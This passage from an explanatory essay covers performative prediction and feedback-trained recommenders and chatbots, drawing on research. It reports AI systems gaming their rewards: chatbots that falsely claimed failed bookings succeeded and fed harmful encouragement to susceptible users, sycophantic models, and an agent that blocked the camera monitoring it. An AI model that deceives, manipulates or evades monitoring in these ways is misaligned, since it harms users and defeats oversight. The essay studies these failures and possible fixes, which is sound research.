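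The coin's stable forecast was nearly as accurate as the optimal one. *Performative Prediction* shows more generally that if the loss is strongly convex, a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. This seems reassuring for operators who only retrain their models.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that the limit is uninformative in many settings, because L is so large that the limit is wider than the whole range of possible models. They construct a problem in which repeated retraining leads to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any possible model.

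Their abstract example has the same mathematics as the following story. A platform decides how heavily to promote folk music, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion creates an audience, so demand at level θ is 0.75θ. The platform earns θ times the demand and pays θ²/2 for the promotion. If it assumes that promotion doesn't affect demand, the best level of promotion equals the demand it observes.

Suppose the platform starts at the maximum, θ = 1. It earns 0.25 and observes a demand of 0.75, so it concludes that it is promoting folk too heavily and cuts back to 0.75. Demand falls to 0.56 and earnings to 0.14. It cuts back again, and earnings fall to 0.08. Each cut is correct given the latest data. Eventually the platform promotes no folk music, observes no demand for it and earns nothing. This result is stable, and it is the worst one available. In Knight's account of taste, something similar happens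 to hip-hop that nobody hears often enough to like.

In this story, β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1, and ε is 0.75. But 0.75 is above half that limit, γ/2β. Miller and colleagues prove that below γ/2β, under a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is always bowl-shaped, so an operator can find its lowest point by repeatedly moving downhill. Above γ/2β, retraining converges to the worst model in some problems. They therefore recommend anticipating the response by first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest risk under that estimate. For the folk platform, this means learning that promotion creates demand.

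An operator who follows this advice needs the kind of evidence that random variation provides, because the folk platform's own log would show only a declining audience. The operator also has to decide what the loss should reward. Choosing θ = 1 is sensible for a platform that wants an audience for folk music, but the same procedure leads to a false forecast in the coin example.

### Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honesty

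In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the makers of a forecasting machine ask only for accuracy. Because many people act on its answers, stocks rise when it predicts they will, and voters follow its election forecasts. One character comes to think of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever. The machine might bring about such a future without anyone being spiteful because, in a line that *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems* quotes, it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

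The same post collects real cases, some of them speculative. In summer 2014 a widely noticed forecast warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened. It proved far too high, apparently in part because it helped trigger the international response. A commenter adds the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. After it was published, traders used it as a guide, so prices moved towards those it gave. These are cases of influence, but none shows a forecaster choosing forecasts for the effect they would have.

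In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine whether a better reward could keep such a forecaster honest. A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores accuracy so that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting their true belief. Squared error does this when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the chance of rain is 70% whatever the forecaster announces, announcing 70% gives the lowest expected error. In the coin example, the same rule rewards an announcement of 83.3%, because the announcement changes the chance.

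Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the true belief the single best report), there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores higher, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if the relationship between forecast and outcome is drawn at random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

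Their bank example shows how much can depend on this. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money. The actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three honest forecasts are possible, 10%, 60% and 90%, and each comes true because people have read it. Squared error doesn't include the harm of a bank failure, so it rates 10% and 90% as equally good, with an expected error of 0.09. Yet the bank probably survives after the first forecast and probably fails after the second. Some dishonest forecasts score better than either. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected error, 0.054, because it makes the actual probability of a run 94.6%.

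With only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can construct a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as required. Such a rule is impractical because it has to penalize some errors far more heavily than others. Suppose that moving the forecast by ten points moves the outcome's probability by at most five, and the designer wants forecasts within one percentage point of the truth. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes errors near a probability of two thirds about 65 times as heavily as errors near one half. A system trained with it might forecast well at two thirds and badly at one half. They also prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no rule can provide the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes, as when a person chooses from a page of recommendations.

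To find out how large the distortion might be, the researchers simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with the forecasts' influence linear and randomly generated. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, close to the 0.094 for the coin's best-scoring forecast. Because the responses to the forecasts were artificial, these figures suggest only that the problem isn't confined to rare, contrived cases.

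Some ways of training a forecaster can avoid rewarding it for changing outcomes. Ordinary retraining does this by treating the latest outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining, small step-by-step adjustments and no-regret learning all lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts under suitable conditions. An earlier remedy is to score forecasts only in cases where they could not have influenced the outcome.

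A forecast learned this way can still do harm. If the newspaper's first forecast is 55%, retraining lowers it to 10%, and if it is 65%, retraining raises it to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but what happens to the bank depends on an arbitrary first guess, just as the first recommendation decided between A and B.

### Honest forecasts and useful ones

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had proved that honest public forecasts exist, but had not shown how to find them. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find them efficiently when forecasts affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, such as a patient's age and smoking history. Because the algorithm may randomise, it works even if the chance of an outcome jumps when the forecast crosses a cut-off, as in the Wisconsin schools. Its forecasts are calibrated overall and within many groups at once, a property computer scientists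 call multicalibration. With n observations, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as it would if the forecasts had no effect, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic on this point.

Someone who checked these forecasts against the data would find no errors, and might conclude that the forecaster was skilled and had no influence on events. Ana's recommender would also pass such a check.

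Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can pass every such test and still do as badly as possible. The example has no features. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the actual chance of the event is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and if the forecast is above 50%, the actual chance is one point lower. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average. But its expected squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible in this setting, because the event then has about a 50% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% would give the event a 1% chance, and a forecast of 100% would give it a 99% chance, so either would reduce the error to 0.01.

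Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as describe them. Oesterheld and colleagues see the same gap between honest and low-error forecasts as a reason to avoid low-error ones. They agree about the mathematics but have different uses for a forecast in mind. A driver, patient or depositor who reads a forecast to decide what to do needs it to be true. An institution that acts on the forecast itself may care more about the outcome.

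In the second case, though, low error is still the wrong goal. A school wants its students to graduate, but a correct forecast of 0% is as accurate as a correct forecast of 100%. Perdomo notes that the loss function can reward graduation directly, for instance by assigning a lower loss to every student who graduates. The school then has to state which outcome it wants, and other people can object to it. Minimising error also favours some outcomes over others, but only because they are easy to predict.

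Fybish and Susnjak report a similar disagreement in the work of the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On what Khosrowi calls the appraisal view, a forecast's influence can be good. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond and adjust the forecast to counteract the effect. Khosrowi finds both views unsatisfactory, because the first may let modellers' values shape forecasts until nobody trusts them, and the second may give up the good a forecast could do.

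### People have memories

The theory fits a navigation app better than a music service. Its distribution map depends only on the model now in use, so, as Perdomo and colleagues state, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Traffic comes close to meeting this condition because last month's jams have mostly cleared. Music listening doesn't, because a year of hearing album A changes a listener, and the same model would then produce different data.

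In the A/B example, recommending A yields a share of 63% at the start and 70% a year later because tastes have changed, so D(θ) has no single value.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add the missing memory. They replace the distribution map with a rule that takes both the deployed model and the current state of the population:

next data = Tr(model, current data).

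Brown and colleagues call their theory stateful, and give conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium near an optimal model. In this equilibrium, called a stable pair, the population no longer changes in response to the model, and the model is the best fit to the population. They use the theory to study groups that learn to respond to a new model at different speeds, for instance because some have more information or money.

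To see how this differs from the simple theory, suppose that constant recommendation moves the unaided share for A towards 62%, covering half the remaining distance each year. The share rises from 48% to 55% after one year and 58.5% after two, while the logged share rises from 63% towards 77%. Retraining the model more often can't bring this equilibrium forward, because tastes take years to settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the best model for the final state may be a poor one for the years before people reach it.

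Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, measured after an operator has deployed it unchanged until the data settle. That criterion can favor a model that changes people's preferences. Suppose that recommending A leads more people to prefer A, while recommending B doesn't alter anyone's tastes. Today, 67% of people choose B when the system recommends it, which gives an expected squared error of 0.221, compared with 0.233 for A. In the long run, the error for A falls to 0.177 because most people have come to prefer it. The model with the lowest long-run error therefore recommends A, though most people originally preferred B.

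Even this criterion works only if the final state doesn't depend on the starting point. Kehrenberg and colleagues define the long-run loss by letting the data settle from an arbitrary initial population. If listeners can end up either loving or ignoring a style, depending on what they heard first, a model has several long-run losses.

In another extension, *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of users changes according to how accurately the model predicts for each group, much as unserved users left the simulated recommender. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also applies when the data depend on every model ever deployed, and when several companies influence the same people, as competing navigation apps do. With several companies, stability means that no company would do better on the data they jointly produce by switching to another model.

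A listener's taste changes because of friends, films and age as well as recommendations. Stateful models usually leave out these other influences and assume that past deployments fully determine the environment, so that the system causes any change in people. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution map vary over time and compares the learner with a moving sequence of stable or optimal models instead of a fixed one. This is more realistic, but it makes the system's share of the change harder to identify.

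There is little data for any of this theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has recorded a distribution map in the real world. Recording one would require an operator to deploy many different models and observe the results of each, which is expensive and sometimes unethical, and the map would cover only the models tried. Researchers instead add an invented response to real data, or invent both. So although the convergence theorem gives a precise threshold for ε, there is no established value of ε for a working feed to compare with it. The theorem also allows for people responding to the model's exact parameters, while in practice they see only its recommendations.

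### Low error is not the user's good

Recommenders usually don't show their forecasts to anyone. YouTube doesn't tell a viewer that they have a 30% chance of finishing a video, but the forecast determines whether the video appears at all. The mathematics is the same as for forecasts that people see, because the model that predicts the viewer's choice also helps to cause it.

A music service that minimises its error in predicting what Ana plays next would do best if she played the same album every time. It can reduce that error by learning her tastes better or by narrowing them, and the loss function rewards both. Oesterheld and colleagues mention recommendation algorithms as a setting where performatively optimal models can be manipulative and undesirable. A stable model is not directly rewarded for narrowing her tastes, but the feedback between its recommendations and her listening may still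 narrow them.

Real platforms seldom aim only for low error. They use their predictions to pick the most valuable items, so the folk music example is closer to their situation. For them, performative optimality means the highest score after people have responded. If the score counts hours watched, the optimal system is the one whose influence produces the most hours, even if viewers regret the time. Viewers' own reports of satisfaction would be a better measure, but those reports depend partly on tastes that earlier recommendations have changed.

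## Why a system that models its influence may exploit it

A recommender can raise its score by changing people as well as by learning their tastes. The strongest objection to modelling influence is that a system that can predict how its recommendations will change people can also find the changes that raise its score. Training will push it towards those changes even if nobody at the company wants that.

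A recommender can exploit its influence only if changing people improves its performance, the training process detects that improvement, and the system is able to change them. The danger therefore depends on how engineers train the recommender as well as on how much it knows.

### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender can change who uses the service, for instance if inflammatory stories attract some readers and drive moderates away. It can also change what a given reader wants to click on. Some of these shifts are what the designers wanted, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes collisions rarer in its own data.

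Krueger and colleagues separate several questions that people tend to run together when they talk about incentives:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if the learner would not.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

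Suppose a news service scores its recommender on accuracy, and teenagers' clicks are harder to predict than pensioners' clicks. This creates an incentive to drive teenagers away. If the recommender is myopic, the incentive stays hidden, because training responds only to the current click and not to who comes back tomorrow. Training that also responds to tomorrow's accuracy would reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not drive teenagers away, because learning which stories put them off may be too hard.

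Developers often hide such incentives without removing them, and may not know it. Changing the training method can then expose an incentive even if the score stays the same. Krueger and colleagues designed their experiments to show this.

### Two tests of whether a learner stays myopic

Both tests offer the learner a way to do better later by doing worse now. A learner passes if it ignores the offer.

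In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and is penalized by squared error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but removes the randomness from one of the next round's targets.

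The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, even though always defecting earns −½ per round and always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because a learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to put its surroundings, which for a recommender are its users, in a state that will earn it more later.

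Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune a model's settings. It runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes the copies' settings. Each learner was still myopic and scored the same way as before, but learners now often failed, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

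Part of the explanation is that selection can work over a longer period than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a different outer method that added up rewards over a fixed number of rounds, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round, so something else must have contributed. They attribute this to correlation between a learner's behavior in successive rounds. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table, and selection favors its current behavior because of that advantage.

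They found the same effect without any outer method, in Q-learning, which in this setting keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. They set it to ignore future rewards completely. Suppose each move follows an identical move 80% of the time. The averages are then

cooperate: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2

defect: 0.8 × (−½) + 0.2 × ½ = −0.3.

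Cooperation looks better, even though defecting would have earned more in every round. In three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, and it still did so in much longer experiments. Across 30 runs, it failed to learn to defect in ten. These failures required a fixed cooperative starting state and one artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

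The learner's simplicity matters more than the rarity of the failure. It had no model of its own influence and gave no weight to the future, but it still acted as if it were investing in a better environment. A recommender could make a similar error in the A/B example, where a year of recommending A raised A's logged share from 63% to 70%. If it attributes the extra seven points to today's recommendation, it will favour A because of an audience that earlier recommendations created.

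### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The more the top article interests readers, the more loyal they become to the service, and seeing a type of article at the top always makes them a little more interested in that type. Every recommender in this simulation therefore changes its readers, and the researchers wanted to know whether population-based training would make the change larger.

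With population-based training, using 20 recommenders and a round of selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but readers' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of reader left. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above about 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This suggests that a recommender must be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence, so a test on a weak system could be falsely reassuring. The pattern held only when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers could change faster than their interests.

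The researchers tried context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both tests this brought behaviour back almost to the level of ordinary learners, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. However, in a population of ten with selection after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. In the news service, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift. The researchers think it doesn't suit that setting because the copies become different from one another, and what works for one group of readers may not work for the next.

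A platform can select for influence even without population-based training. Companies routinely run several versions of a recommender on different groups of users for some weeks and keep the one that does best. If a version does best partly because it has changed its own group, the company is selecting for influence, even if every version is myopic. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this slower kind of selection. The ad experiment at Bing avoided it in much the same way as context swapping does. It randomised each page separately, so any change in a user's habits affected all the settings alike. As a result, the experiment couldn't detect slow effects, and no setting could gain an advantage from them.

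### Tampering with users

Some recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning to maximise their total reward over a sequence of actions, which by design exposes them to the incentive to influence people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting influence user tampering. It distinguishes tampering that a system could learn, because changing users would raise its expected reward, from tampering that the system exploits. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change people's preferences.

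Their simulated recommender recommends 30 political articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. Based on research into polarisation on social media, the simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's. The recommender uses Q-learning, this time with future rewards included. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user has clicked.

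With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them the left-wing articles they had become keener to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, articles that matched their existing tastes. The strategy also appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

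One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing the right-wing article therefore loses 0.3 expected clicks, and a system that counts only the next click would never do it. A system that also counts later clicks might, if seeing the article makes the user more likely to click left-wing articles afterwards. A lasting rise of 1.5 percentage points would make up the loss over 20 further recommendations, and a rise of 0.01 points would be enough over 3,000.

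However, an influence that small would be very hard to detect among noisy clicks, so the incentive could exist on a real platform without any system learning to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, and the field experiments found much weaker effects on attitudes. The simulation also used a basic form of Q-learning because it is proven to approach the best strategy, a guarantee that the larger neural versions lack.

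A crude alternative performed about as well. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the similar results also mean that an operator in this setting could give up the manipulation with almost no loss in performance.

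### Learning people's weaknesses

A recommender can exploit people without changing them. In Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a simulated service picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five more describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on that user. Each video has ten matching numbers. If r is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and w the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses,

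chance of finishing the video = exp(−r² − w²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100r².

A benefit of zero means the video is no better than whatever else the user would have done with the time. The tricks affect whether people watch but add nothing to the benefit. For example, a video with r² = 0.05 and w² = 0.70 has a 47% chance of holding the user and a benefit of 5. A second video with r² = 0.14 and w² = 0.12 has a 77% chance and a benefit of −4, and the service will choose the second video.

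Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew both people's preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them worse off, with a benefit of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got people to finish only 46%, but its users gained about 3. A third system tried to maximise viewing and started with knowledge of preferences alone. It did the least harm at first, but it gradually learned people's weaknesses from what they watched and its recommendations got worse for them, so withholding knowledge of weaknesses only delayed the harm.

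The size of these effects follows from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but their argument raises a problem for correction as well as planning. The same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, so nobody can work out what people want from behaviour alone. A system that tries to correct for people's mistakes must therefore assume what those mistakes are, and a system rewarded for viewing could use the same information to exploit those mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer to teach a system people's values directly than to have it learn their biases and deduce their values from what they do.

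### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Developers of language models have traditionally paid annotators to judge answers. User feedback is free and reflects what customers like, but it also means that a model learns from the same people it is trained to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this could lead to by repeatedly retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

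The experiments used four settings. In the first, users discussed a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. In the second, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

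Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining in every setting. The chatbot encouraged drug use, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Training used conversations of only one or two turns, so none of this required long-term planning. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly further.

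The researchers then made only 2% of users in the drug-use setting susceptible, meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users encouragement and the other 98% sensible advice. In a simplified case where 98% of people approve only of good advice and 2% only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval. It can do better only by telling the groups apart. Personalisation makes this possible and also hides the harm from most users and testers.

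The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did raise the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests mostly failed to detect the harmful models anyway, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored no differently than before training. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot instead discouraged people from booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

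Critics objected that the susceptible users were described to the model as gullible. Micah Carroll conceded online that this was a poor design choice. But in preliminary follow-up experiments without that cue, models still found the susceptible users, and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. Carroll also pointed out that the failed bookings didn't depend on gullibility, since no user could see the error. The more serious limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues cited a study in which models had learned to mislead human evaluators, but Carroll later pointed to a post about whether that study's evidence is valid.

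### Chatbots trained on real users

A ChatGPT update in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, provided evidence from real users. The update made the GPT-4o model more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These included training on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, as well as changes to the model's memory of users and to how recent its data were. Because the changes were combined, the episode is better evidence about detecting sycophancy than about the effects of user feedback. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried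 the update in a test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' verdict. That verdict couldn't settle whether the model was sycophantic, because users may approve of a model that flatters them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

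Later that year, engineers at Meta published a controlled comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart from users, who gave one to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users with at least a million prompts each:

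| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Like Krueger's Q-learner, the chatbots acted on a correlation in their past rewards, and nothing in the training required them to model what users were thinking.

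This was much milder than the behaviour in the 2024 simulations. Han and colleagues kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout. They checked for changes in tone and obvious tricks, but not for different treatment of a small group of users, so their results don't rule that out.

Live testing can catch some failures of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that its developers trained for engagement between January 2024 and April 2025. Before version 12's release, the model that predicted users' preferences scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Version 12 also used far more emoji. But in a test with real users, engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a figure above 65% as a warning.

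They discovered the problem because the predictor rated the new version highly but users did not like it. If flattery had kept people talking, engagement would have risen and the new version would have passed the same test, giving false reassurance, as OpenAI's test had.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this danger is realistic. It examines real conversations with AI assistants and flags those with the potential to disempower the user. For every type of disempowerment it considers, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs up than average. A developer who trained on these ratings without further checks would therefore reward many such conversations. The result doesn't show that users preferred the disempowering parts, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

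More capable models may make the problem worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring users' biases, not because they know less. If so, the objection to modelling influence applies even when no engineer has decided to model it, since a sufficiently capable model infers a lot about its users from the conversation.

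### Whether ignorance protects anyone

Defenders of modelling reply that a system still influences people when it doesn't model its influence, but the influence goes unobserved. Much of the evidence supports them. The recommenders in Krueger's news service changed their readers under every training method. The Q-learner and the chatbot that kept saying goodbye exploited patterns in their rewards without an explicit model of their influence. Gorman and Armstrong's system learned people's weaknesses although it wasn't given them at the start. An operator that has never measured its system's influence also can't apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, which depends on what the system would have recommended if it had no effect on people's preferences.

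But the reply overlooks a difference between kinds of influence. Carroll separates accidental side effects from influence that training rewards, and describes most recommenders as myopic, meaning that they pick the item most likely to get a response now. They may make people's viewing more alike, but nothing in their training favours that result, and clickbait that wins a click today might make someone harder to predict tomorrow. Accidental influence can do serious harm, but it isn't directed at whatever change in people would earn the most reward, and it doesn't automatically become better directed as the system improves.

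Keeping a learner myopic is therefore valuable. Ordinary learners passed Krueger's tests, and in the news service they changed readers' interests more slowly and less overall than the recommenders with population-based training. But a new tuning method or a more capable model can remove this protection without changing the score.

A separate team that measures influence could notice when that happens without passing anything to the model, but its results can still affect the model through the company's decisions. If the company releases a version because the team found that it raises engagement over six months, the company is doing by hand what population-based training does automatically. It could instead use the measurements only to reject versions that change people too much. That would stop rewarding the influence the team can measure, but the model might still learn kinds it can't, just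 as filtering out the booking chatbot's lies left it with a subtler way to get approval.

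## Designs that remove the incentive to influence people

Some researchers have tried to change the training so that the system gets no reward for influencing people, rather than filtering out manipulation after it appears. A designer can leave later rewards out of the score, score the system only where it could not have affected anyone, or calculate the score as if people's tastes had developed without the system's influence.

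Recommenders have traditionally ignored later rewards, and many still do, but more platforms now train them for long-term engagement. There is no public record of a platform deploying any of the more elaborate designs. Researchers have tested those designs on simulated users, in small artificial worlds and on language models doing laboratory tasks.

### How far ahead to look

A myopic recommender can know a lot about its users, but its training scores each recommendation only on the immediate response. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the effects of lengthening the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the score. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that both sides were partly right.

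A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, because the system can't complete it within the period that training scores. It also removes the reward for influence whose benefits arrive late. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile once the horizon reaches three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward per step, a system with a long enough horizon will always do best by changing them, because the extra reward keeps accumulating and eventually outweighs the temporary loss.

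But a system with a short horizon also ignores the delayed harms of its influence. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. According to the same paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

The range of designs that avoid both problems can be narrow. Suppose a news service picks one of three strategies and sticks to it. Good articles earn one point per visit. Clickbait earns 1.5 points on the first visit and 0.6 on each later one. Cultivating outrage earns 0.5 on each of the first ten visits, but 1.3 on every visit after that, because readers have become keener.

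| Visits counted | Good articles | Clickbait | Cultivating outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 122 |

In this invented example, the service favours good articles if it counts between three and 26 visits. If readers became outraged after one visit instead of ten, the service would favour clickbait at one or two visits and outrage from three onwards, so no horizon would lead it to favour good articles. To choose a safe horizon, the operator has to measure how quickly the recommendations change people.

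With language models, it is less clear what "myopic" means. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a model trained to predict the next word still has to look ahead, since predicting a chess move involves working out the replies. Training also adjusts the model's early computations to help it predict later words, so the model can predict the next word less accurately in order to predict later ones better. Neither gives the model an incentive to influence people. In informal experiments, researchers trained four ordinary models and four in which they had blocked that adjustment. Blocking it reduced performance slightly in the smallest models and more in larger ones. It wouldn't protect users of an assistant that trains on their reactions, because the incentive to influence them comes from those reactions.

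### Approval in place of results

Myopia has another cost, which is that the system also ignores good effects that take time. It would never offer Ana an unfamiliar album that she will skip today and love after a few hearings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the one-step horizon but add an overseer who judges how useful each action will be later:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

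An overseer who expects Ana to come to like the album can approve the recommendation immediately, but that approval must not depend on what Ana does afterward. If it did, the system could learn by trial and error which sequences of recommendations raise later approval, including sequences that no overseer would understand or want. Without that feedback, the system has an incentive to earn the current reward and approval, but not to set up later ones.

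The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its score depended partly on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of high-quality tests. In a small grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block the camera that monitored it and collect a reward twice, while training with MONA did not.

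MONA doesn't remove the incentive to win approval dishonestly within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a flattering answer earns its reward immediately. MONA would therefore have done little to stop the chatbots that learned to please simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. It also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The researchers think the risks from today's systems are too limited to justify this drawback, so they don't recommend using MONA now.

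A later paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), rebuilds the camera experiment and compares an ideal overseer with noisy, mistaken and learned ones. The learned overseer combines two models, one that predicts whether behaviour is what the designer intended and one that predicts whether it exploits the score. A feed would also need a learned overseer, because nobody can judge billions of recommendations by hand. The easiest training data to collect would be what users did after seeing the recommendations, but using it would bring back the feedback that MONA is designed to exclude.

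### Forecasts that nobody reads

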